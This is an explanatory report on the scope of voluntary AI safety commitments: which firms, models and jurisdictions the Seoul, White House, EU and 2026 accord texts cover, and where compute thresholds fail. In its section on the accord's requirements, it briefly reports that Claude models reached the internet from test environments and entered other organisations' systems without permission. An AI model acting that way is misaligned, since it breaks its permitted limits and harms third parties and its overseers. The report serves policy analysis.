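# The scope of voluntary AI safety commitments: which firms, products and jurisdictions they cover

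## What a voluntary safety commitment is and how its scope is written

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise, not required by law, to follow certain practices in building, securing or releasing AI systems. AI developers have made a series of these promises since 2023, mostly at the request of governments. Companies typically promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, guard it against theft, and publish some account of what they found. A few promises go further. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they were to set in advance. The quotation is from the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

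A safety commitment is voluntary if a company can choose whether to sign it, whatever the consequences of breaking it. Those are usually embarrassment and perhaps a cooler relationship with the government that asked for the commitment, rather than a fine or a court case. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pact on internal controls and audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the industry to police itself. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is unusual because companies can choose whether to sign it, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties on them either way.

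A convener drafts the text and collects the signatures. Often the convener is a single government, as with the White House in 2023 and again in 2026. It can also be a group of governments at a summit, as when Britain and South Korea gathered the Seoul signatures, or a trade body. The AI Industry Alliance of China collected promises from Chinese developers in December 2024, and the signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The convener influences scope by choosing whom to invite. In August 2026 White House staff briefed selected companies on a new framework for testing advanced models before release. Companies without an invitation did not learn what was in it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

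Companies have reasons to sign even though signing costs money and can delay a product. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, gives three reasons why companies welcomed the executive order of June 2026 that set up the testing framework. First, the terms did not exist yet, and participating companies would help write them. Second, agreeing to a voluntary scheme is the best argument against a compulsory one. Third, the large developers sell to the federal government and want to sell it more. An agency that buys AI can make participation a condition of bidding, or count it in a bidder's favour, without any new statute. Tillipman points to FedRAMP, a federal scheme for vetting cloud services, which began as guidance and soon became a practical requirement for selling those services to agencies. An anonymous source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means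 for China* (2026) said companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces".

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the disclaimer means little. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, which other developers could take as a warning. Tillipman's argument is more general, since it does not depend on how one administration treated one company. Both arguments concern American firms and the American government, so they explain much less about Seoul, where the two host governments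 had no comparable power over most of the companies on the list. Softer motives, such as reputation and a preference for flexible rules over rigid ones, probably mattered more there. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the light wording of the Seoul text as a sign of that preference.

### Terms that recur in the texts

Nearly all of these promises concern the *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The Center for American Progress notes that this makes the frontier a moving, relative benchmark. An unchanged model can drop out of the class when rivals release better ones.

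Some rule-writers prefer a fixed numerical cut-off, usually in *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. This cut-off is called a *compute threshold*. President Biden's 2023 executive order set it at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25, a tenth as many.

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or its partners control.

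*Internal deployment* is a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. For example, a model that writes code for its own developer for six months before launch is in internal deployment during those months. Critics have called internal deployment a blind spot in many earlier proposals (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

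A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The Seoul signatories each promised to publish one before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The requirement has since entered law. CSIS compared nine texts, including six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code and the Seoul commitments, and found that all of them call for a safety framework.

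### The parts of a scope clause

The nine texts compared largely agree on what a developer should do but disagree on which developers should do it and for which models. Two commitments with nearly identical duties can therefore apply to very different amounts of AI development, depending on the *scope clause*, the words that specify which organisations, systems, activities and places a commitment covers.

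The words that set a commitment's scope are often scattered through the document rather than collected in a single clause. The Seoul text lists the companies at the top, sets out their duties in eight numbered paragraphs, and limits those duties to frontier systems only in the definitions at the end. A reader who stopped at the duties would miss that limit and misunderstand what the companies had promised.

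A company that has formally joined a commitment is a *signatory*. The commitment does not apply to any other company, however large or capable. A list of signatories does not fully settle who is covered, because companies have subsidiaries, parents and partners. The UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists "Google / Google DeepMind" as one signatory, while the commitments themselves list only "Google". A commitment has *firm-level scope* if it applies to a company and covers all of its relevant conduct.

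A commitment's *product-level scope* is the set of a signatory's systems that it covers. Many commitments cover only models that meet some criterion, such as a capability level or a compute threshold, which leaves out most of the signatory's products. The criterion can also be how a company distributes the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the US testing framework of August 2026 covers only closed models.

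*Jurisdiction-level scope* ties a promise to a country or market, which may be where the company is based, where it develops its models or where it sells them. These can be different places, since a company with its headquarters in Paris can train a model in Texas and sell it in Japan. The Seoul text refers to geography only through each company's "home government", which the signatories defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters.

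Two smaller questions are which activities the promise covers and how long it lasts. A developer trains a model, often uses it internally, and then releases it, and a duty may begin at any of these stages. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment in every case, but before and during training only "as appropriate", which is a much weaker undertaking. A text may contain a deadline for some task, an end date, both or neither. The Seoul text has a deadline for publishing the frameworks but no end date, and signatories can change their approach if they explain the change publicly. A company may also make its promise depend on something outside its control, such as its rivals doing the same. This is a *conditional commitment*, which can lapse even if the text contains no end date.

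An invented clause shows how the questions work together:

> Each signatory will test its frontier models for dangerous capabilities before it offers them to customers in Canada, until the end of 2028.

The commitment binds its signatories and covers frontier models, but which models count as frontier depends on a definition that the sentence does not contain. It applies in Canada on the basis of sales there. It covers commercial release and expires on 31 December 2028.

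An imaginary signatory, Larkspur, finishes training a frontier model in January 2027. Its engineers start using the model in February, and Larkspur launches it in Brazil in June and in Canada in September. The clause requires Larkspur to finish the tests by September, so it can comply even though its staff have used an untested model for seven months and Brazilian customers have used it for three. If a competitor that never signed launches an equally capable model in Canada that June, nobody has promised to test that model. Each of these cases is a *coverage gap*, meaning a firm, system or activity that poses the risk a commitment addresses but falls outside its scope.

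Small edits can change a commitment's scope a lot. If "before it offers them to customers in Canada" became "before anyone uses them", Larkspur would have to test in January, wherever it planned to sell. If "its frontier models" became "every model it builds", the commitment would also cover small models that could hardly hurt anyone, and the added cost might put companies off signing. The competitor would be covered only if it joined, whatever the wording.

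Most commitments combine these limits, but usually one of them mostly determines what is covered. A rough way to identify it is to ask what a company would have to change to escape the duty. If the company would have to withdraw its signature, the main limit is the firm. If switching to a different model would be enough, it is the product, and if changing its market or headquarters would be enough, it is the jurisdiction.

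### The main commitments since 2023

The table applies that rough test to seven commitments. For some of them, the number of firms depends on the date, because several lists grew after launch. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported that eight companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined the White House commitments in a second round. Seoul opened with 16 signatories, and CSIS puts the later total at 20. The G7 code has no list of signatories, because the governments addressed it to any organisation that develops advanced AI.

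The participants in the US testing framework are the hardest to count. The White House announced in early August 2026 that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but has published neither the text nor a list of participants. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names six participants: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration was still withholding key documents from a nonprofit that had sued for them.

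| Commitment | Convener | Number of firms | Main unit of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | US government (Biden) | 7, then 8 more in September 2023 | Product: models more powerful than any then on release |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 governments | No list of signatories | Product: the most advanced AI systems |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | 16, later 20 | Product: frontier models and systems |
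| Chinese AI safety commitments, December 2024 | AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body | 17 | Jurisdiction: developers based in China |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | European Commission | About 26 in August 2025 | Jurisdiction: models on the EU market |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | US government (Trump) | No official count; 6 known by name | Product: "covered frontier models" |
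| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | US government (Trump) | 6 | Firm: the company's controls, auditors and board |

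## Commitments that bind the whole company

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is the clearest example of an AI commitment that covers a whole company, because most of its duties concern how the company is run, such as keeping a safety team and letting in outside auditors.

The main difficulty with a company-wide commitment is defining "the company". A large developer is a group of legal entities, often with shares in other developers, and it can merge, change its name or lose most of its staff while the commitment is in force.

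### How a company joins

Joining a voluntary commitment takes little effort. Someone circulates a text, an executive agrees to it on the company's behalf, and the convener publishes the company's name. The White House accord is one page long, plus a page for signatures.

Unusually, one of the signatories wrote the first draft. In *'This is a start'*, Stan (2026) relays reports from Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support among the guests, and two of Politico's sources said that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

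Five chief executives signed the accord: Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. The signatories' rank matters because the accord is not legally enforceable, so much of its credibility comes from their authority to direct staff and spend money.

However, the accord requires an independent committee of the board, which a chief executive can't create alone because boards set up their own committees. This may be why the companies made only a tentative commitment in the timetable they agreed in December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they "aim" to have such a committee meet by the end of January.

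Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also lists Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and two executives from Palantir, a data analytics company, among the guests who did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon are the important non-signatories because both train large models and rent out the computers that other developers use to run theirs. Both signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, which still apply to them, but neither has made the accord's promise to hire an outside auditor.

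### Which parts of the company a promise covers

A company is legally separate from its owners and from the companies it owns. If a parent signs a contract, its subsidiaries are not automatically parties to it. Commercial lawyers usually solve this by writing the contract to cover the signatory and its "affiliates", meaning any entity that controls the signatory, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. Control often means holding more than half the votes. A separate clause extends the contract to "successors and assigns", so that a buyer of the business takes on the signatory's duties.

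Most of the AI commitments have no such clauses. The Seoul text lists organisations by their everyday names and does not mention affiliates or successors. Press accounts that quote the accord's main requirements at length do not mention such a clause either.

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary signatory from the previous section, joins a commitment of this kind. It trains its models in a wholly owned subsidiary, owns half of a joint venture with a telephone company, and has a 20% stake in a start-up.

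The subsidiary is the easy case because Larkspur can tell it what to do, and few people would accept the excuse that the promise covered only the parent. The joint venture is harder because Larkspur needs its partner's agreement to impose anything, and the partner never signed the commitment. The promise almost certainly doesn't cover the start-up, even if Larkspur sells the start-up's model to its own customers.

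Google signed the accord, but it is a subsidiary of Alphabet, and the independent directors sit on Alphabet's board. The committee that the accord calls for would presumably have to be part of that board too, so Alphabet would have to carry out a commitment that Google signed.

The ties among Musk's companies are more complicated. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla, the carmaker, bought $2 billion of xAI shares shortly before Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took xAI over. Musk also runs Tesla, which trains AI for its cars and robots. A broad enough affiliates clause might have extended xAI's commitments to Tesla. Without one, Musk's signature for xAI is hard to read as a promise by Tesla, which is a separate listed company with its own board and shareholders.

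Companies that supply computing power further complicate the accord's coverage. In May 2026 Musk's AI business announced that it would give Anthropic access to Colossus 1, one of the world's largest AI supercomputers, according to China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). The accord's duties apply to a company's own models, so Anthropic is responsible for whatever it trains there. Anthropic also signed the accord, so those models are covered. If the customer had not signed, the supercomputer's owner could comply fully with the accord while renting it out to train a model that nobody had promised to check.

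### When a signatory loses its staff or its independence

Inflection AI was one of the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to other businesses.

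Inflection's promise still formally stood, but the people who would have carried it out now worked elsewhere. Two months later, Inflection appeared on the Seoul list of companies promising to manage the risks of frontier models, although it had lost the team that built its own.

The consequences were probably small in this case, because the researchers moved to Microsoft, which had made the same promises in 2023. Had they gone to a company that had signed nothing, the promises would still have bound only their old company. Competition law deals better with such moves. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that hiring the team and licensing the models amounted to a merger, although it then cleared the deal. The regulator could look at where the capability had gone, which a list of company names does not record.

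xAI, by contrast, kept its business but lost its separate existence. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 as an independent company and became a SpaceX subsidiary through a share swap in February 2026. That alone should not have affected the promise, since the company that made it still existed. In May, Musk announced that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company". By July, after SpaceX's stock market listing in June, the business had taken the name SpaceXAI, according to it-daily.

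Most reports of the September accord described Musk as signing for xAI. By December, the White House was listing SpaceX among the signatories, and SpaceX had agreed to the same deadlines as the other five. SpaceX therefore seems to have succeeded xAI as a signatory to the accord.

It is less certain whether the Seoul commitments still apply to Musk's AI business. When two companies merge, the surviving one normally inherits the other's legal obligations, whereas a company that only buys another's assets takes on mainly the obligations it agrees to. But a voluntary promise creates few legal obligations to inherit in either case, so the answer depends mostly on whether SpaceX is willing to say publicly that the commitments still apply. Its December meeting with American officials concerned only the accord.

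Consumer law has sometimes filled this kind of gap. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission warned Facebook, which was buying WhatsApp, that WhatsApp's privacy promises to its users would still hold after the sale. The commission could do that because misleading consumers is illegal. That law applies less clearly to a promise made to a government about testing for biological weapons risks, and political support for trying to apply it seems weak. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

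### What the White House accord requires

The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and each signatory agrees to four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes them at length:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. It does this during both training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
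2. **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The wording about hacking was a response to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

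Only the internal controls deal directly with models. The other three requirements apply to the organisation, so they would work just as well for a model that nobody has designed yet. This is the main advantage of a commitment that binds a whole firm. The accord needs no compute threshold and does not depend on predicting what the next dangerous system will look like.

The accord also applies earlier than most commitments. Its controls cover training, when the Seoul duties are much weaker. Because it refers to deployment in general rather than public release, it can fairly be read as covering a model that a company uses only internally. It is less clear which models the accord covers, because it is addressed to companies with frontier models but applies the internal controls to "their models", which could mean the frontier ones or all of them.

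Auditors check each company against its own controls, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. This is a weakness because two signatories could pass their audits with very different levels of protection. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which would narrow the difference if those standards are specific.

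The September text also had no dates, but the companies supplied some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the dates is slightly odd, since a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards the auditor would check.

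Outsiders should at least be able to tell easily whether the companies have met these deadlines, since a team or a contract with an auditor either exists or doesn't. It is much harder for them to judge whether the team can delay a launch or the auditor can see an unreleased model, which are the things that would make a company safer. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is not known what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

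The signatories accept in the text that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense. If Congress did so, it would have to define the covered companies properly, and Microsoft and Amazon could no longer exempt themselves by declining to sign.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, the day after the task force meeting, King Charles III held a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements about how people should develop and use AI. The name comes from the Scottish house where he had brought together about 60 people, many from technology companies, in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions to produce the text.

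Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and developers should test it rigorously before deployment. Humans must keep responsibility for decisions to kill someone, convict them or refuse them medical care. Governments should agree internationally on red lines, for example on biological weapons, according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*. Developers and deployers should share responsibility for harms they could have foreseen, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Deployers are businesses that use someone else's model in their own products or services, so the principles address many more kinds of company than the accord does.

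It is less clear which companies have promised to follow the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories". LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reports that leading firms agreed to the principles but does not mention signing. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), a repost and the weakest of these sources, is the only one to state outright that no company formally signed.

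The organiser's own account fits that last version best, and most likely nobody signed the principles. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes the companies as having "contributed to the development of the Principles". It lists no signatories and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. In the same announcement, George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, says "we welcome" the principles, which is much weaker than promising to follow them.

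According to Freedom Bunker, royal sources told the Press Association that the companies showed voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the reception. That is a strange test. By it, Microsoft and Amazon support the principles because they took part in the Dumfries process, but they also attended the White House lunch in September, and nobody thinks that committed them to the accord.

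Anthropic's chief executive signed the accord in person, but the company sent its regional policy lead to the palace. The King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but because the discussions were confidential, outsiders cannot tell which company accepted which sentence.

The principles may still have influence. Employees can quote them to their managers, and a government can use them as a starting point, as Britain might when it seeks a global AI agreement during its G20 presidency. But they have no signatories, reporting or enforcement, so they do not apply to whole companies in any useful sense, and a company that ignored them could say it had only helped with the wording.

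### The argument for regulating developers instead of models

The best-known case for aiming rules at companies is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan. The paper argues that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than particular models. Such a law would cover a developer because of some fact about its business, such as its annual spending on AI research and development.

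One of their reasons is that a model's measurable features are poor guides to how dangerous it is. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, but developers have since found ways to improve a model with little extra training compute, such as letting it reason longer before answering. A compute threshold that covers the right models this year may miss them next year. A company's spending changes more slowly and is harder to disguise.

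Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the risk comes from what a developer does across its whole business. A developer has to protect its research secrets as well as its finished models, and decide how its staff may use unreleased systems. Regulating these things one model at a time makes little sense. Bank supervision follows similar logic, since a bank can fail through the combined effect of loans that each looked sensible.

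Their last main reason is that a high spending threshold exempts start-ups and universities and limits the paperwork to companies that can afford it.

These points are about statutes, and only some of them apply to voluntary promises. The point about risk arising across the business applies fully. If internal use and security are company-wide problems, a company-wide promise suits them whether or not a law backs it. The point about compute also applies, and the accord already uses it. The point about cost matters less, because a start-up that finds a voluntary commitment too expensive can decline to join.

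A firm-level promise resembles the law that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted, but it covers only the firms that sign, which is a large loss. A statute with a spending threshold applies to every developer above the threshold, willing or not. Microsoft and Amazon would exceed almost any plausible threshold, yet the accord does not cover them. A legislature can also define affiliates and successors, count spending across a corporate group and empower a regulator to inspect the books. Signatories have to supply these provisions themselves or leave them out.

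There are two serious objections to drawing the line around large firms. The first is that it leaves out small, capable firms. A small team can build a dangerous model on a modest budget by starting from an open-weight model that somebody else paid to train, or by training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Spending is a good guide to who will reach a new capability first, but a worse guide to who will have it two years later, when it costs much less. Voluntary lists also miss small firms, because conveners tend to invite famous companies.

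The other objection is that a company-wide commitment also covers a large firm's harmless products. Google makes spam filters and translation tools as well as frontier models, and auditing all of them to the same standard would waste effort that the dangerous systems need. This objection seems easier to answer. A company-wide commitment can still focus on the firm's most capable models, and some newer laws set criteria for both the firm and the model. But somebody then has to define a frontier model, and firm-level scope was supposed to make that definition less important.

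### One set of promises for very different companies

Applying commitments to whole companies also presumes that the same duties make sense for every company. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. They turned the 2023 commitments into 30 indicators and used public evidence up to the end of 2024 to score the 16 companies that had signed by then. Several of the commitments applied only to certain models, but each company received one overall score, so the results show how well one list of duties suited 16 different businesses.

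The average score was 53%. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%. Apple joined alone in July 2024. If the overall figure is a simple average, Apple must have scored below 20%, though it had only about five months to publish anything.

The first group may have been more sincere, since they negotiated the text and had the most public attention on them. But they were also mostly companies that built large general-purpose models, which the text was about. The September group included Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, Scale AI, which prepared training data, and Salesforce, which sells business software. Some of the duties had little to do with their work. A low score could therefore mean either that a company neglected a promise or that the promise hardly applied to it.

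The scores also measure disclosure, which is not quite the same as compliance. This matters most for the promise to protect model weights from theft, for which the paper gives two different averages, 17% and 22.9%, both far below the overall mean. Some of these companies may well have had good security but preferred not to describe it, because a detailed account would help thieves. The low averages show that outsiders could not confirm the promise was kept, but they are weaker evidence that companies broke it.

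Signatories to the provenance promise agreed to develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to tell when a picture or recording came from AI. The promise covered only audio and visual material, and companies whose models produced neither received full marks. This scoring is partly reasonable, because a company with no image generator has no images to mark, but it makes a company that did nothing look as if it had acted on the promise.

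Counting indicators as met when they do not apply can noticeably raise a company's total. A company that meets 12 of 30 equally weighted indicators scores 40%. If three of those 12 count as met only because they do not apply, and the researchers dropped them, the company would score 9 out of 27, or 33%. A company with a narrow business can therefore look more responsible than one that makes image generators and has watermarked most of their output.

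Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring promises to a company's place in the AI supply chain. A chip maker might promise to know who its large customers are, and a data supplier might promise to screen its data for material that would help someone build a weapon. A company that builds products on other people's models could promise to report failures back to the developer.

The 2026 accord does not follow this advice. Nvidia trains models and took on the same four layers as OpenAI and Anthropic, but those layers have little bearing on the chips it sells to other developers, which are its main contribution to frontier AI.

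## Commitments that bind particular models

A commitment that applies to models avoids most questions about parent companies, mergers and boards, but its drafters have to decide which models it covers. They can compare a new model with rival models or the company's earlier ones, set a compute threshold, or test whether the model can do something dangerous.

### Comparing a model with other models

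In two 2023 documents, the White House used different comparisons to define which models the commitments covered. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied the July signatories' duties to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as that frontier. *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) limited the September signatories' duties to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

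In both texts, the limit applies only to promises that mention particular models, such as those on testing, safety reports and protecting weights. General promises, such as researching bias, apply to the company whatever it builds.

The September wording suited the companies that signed it, several of which were well behind the leaders. Under the July wording, IBM or Salesforce might have gone years without releasing a covered model. But the White House also weakened the text by adding a qualification. The September signatories agreed to look at risks such as weapons development and hacking only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

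The word "current" in the July text is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4 permanently, and almost any serious model released today is above it. If it means the date of each new release, only a model more powerful than any before it counts. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, take it to mean the state of the art at the time of release. The drafters probably intended this, since they wrote about a frontier and gave the named models only as examples.

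Outsiders can roughly apply the July test by comparing published benchmark scores. But neither text defines "overall more powerful", and a model can lead its rivals at coding while trailing them at writing, so in practice the company decides whether its model qualifies. Wang and colleagues, who scored the signatories' conduct, recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them.

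The September test is harder to check because it refers to the best model a company has "produced", which could include one it has never released. A company that kept a strong model for its own use could release a weaker one without taking on any duty. The July wording avoids this problem because it compares new models with released ones.

Both comparisons adjust automatically as models improve, but they also miss dangers that have become common. Suppose one company releases the first model that can help an amateur make a pathogen, and a year later ten companies have such models. Under the July wording, the last nine may not have had to test theirs.

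Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on this problem for two Washington think tanks in 2023, distinguish a frontier that moves with the field from a fixed level of risk. They favour the moving frontier, mainly because they wanted governments to learn about models with new abilities. It suits that purpose well but suits the White House commitments less well, because companies test for weapons risks to prevent a harm that stays just as bad when more models can cause it.

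### An example with two companies

Suppose that a single scale measures general capability, and that company A's best model scores 100 and company B's scores 70. Suppose also that there is a third rule, in addition to the two White House rules, that covers any model scoring at least 90. The companies then release four models in the order shown.

| Release | July rule: beats every released model | September rule: beats the company's own best | Fixed line at 90 |
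|---|---|---|---|
| B releases an 85 | Outside (the best is 100) | Inside (B's best was 70) | Outside |
| A releases a 95 | Outside (the best is 100) | Outside (A's best is 100) | Inside |
| A releases a 110 | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| B releases a 105 | Outside (the best is now 110) | Inside (B's best was 85) | Inside |

A's 95 might be a cheaper version of its best model. It is nearly as capable, and its lower price may attract many more users, but A has not promised to test it under either White House rule.

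B's 105 is a worse case for the July rule. It is more capable than any model that existed before A's latest release, and B has never handled a model this strong. The July rule would have covered the same model, with the same dangers, if B had released it a week before A's 110. B could therefore escape the duty by waiting for A to release first.

The September rule can cover too much. If company C's best model scores 10 and C releases one that scores 12, C has to test the new model for weapons risks, even though customers can already buy models several times as capable.

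A fixed threshold handles all of these cases sensibly, but only for a while. As the technology improves, small free models will also score above 90, and the rule will cover nearly every model. Raising the threshold would make the list manageable again, but if models become dangerous at 90, it would also exempt dangerous ones.

### Compute thresholds

Neither White House text contains a compute threshold, but the laws on frontier models rely heavily on such thresholds. Maldonado compares several in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York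 and Illinois have adopted similar definitions.

A developer can estimate training compute with a standard rule of thumb. It multiplies six by the number of weights in the model and by the number of *tokens*, or fragments of words, in the training data. Suppose that Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, trains a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

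The model's training compute is above the EU's threshold and well below California's. Larkspur can calculate this before training starts, so it knows then which duties to expect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists this predictability as one of the main advantages of compute thresholds. Capability tests cannot provide it, because there is no model to test before training.

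Outsiders can calculate a model's training compute if they know the size of the model and of its training data, but developers of closed models often keep these secret. They can also estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, and a cloud provider that rents out the chips is well placed to do so. The US government has classified the threshold in its 2026 testing framework, so the public can't check whether a model meets it.

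Developers can also arrange their work to stay below a threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to an American rule that makes banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer might divide training into stages and count only the largest. It could also use *distillation*, training a small model on the answers of a bigger one. The small model gains much of the bigger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that amendments in March 2026 removed that coverage.

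### Why a fixed number of operations loses its meaning

When the Biden administration set a threshold of 10^26 training operations in 2023, no model on the market had used that many. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so. According to Maldonado, the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado objects that lawmakers meant to cover only a handful.

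Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Developers find more efficient model designs, choose better training data and waste less of each training run. If these improvements halve the compute needed for a dangerous capability every year, one that takes 10^26 operations today will take 6.25 × 10^24 in four years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

These two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. A government has to keep raising it to cover only a few leading models, but keep lowering it to cover the same dangerous capability. Maldonado wants the definition to follow the frontier, so that exceptional rules apply to few models. That would be a good way to limit paperwork, but it would exempt older capabilities whether or not they had become safe.

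Extra computing at the time of use causes a different problem. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and writing more steps usually improves its answers to hard problems. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each weight, so Larkspur's model needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. A plain answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer takes about 8 × 10^16, or 200 times as many.

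The training compute is 3.6 × 10^25 in both cases, so both fall on the same side of any training-compute threshold. Larkspur could improve its product a good deal by letting the model run longer before it answers, without changing the model's legal status.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that this shift undermines much of the existing regulation. The AI Act counts the cumulative compute that a developer uses for training, and Caputo doubts that this wording can be read to include reasoning at the time of use. Caputo also suggests that ever-larger training runs may be reaching their limits. The argument doesn't depend on that prediction, because two models with the same training compute can now differ greatly in what they can do.

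Compute still works reasonably well as a first filter. The EU's presumption applies to any model that exceeds 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities are equivalent. A commitment that used compute as its only test would have no way to cover such a model.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The most direct approach is to ask whether a model can do what people are worried about. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI research. For example, a model reaches one of the AI research levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

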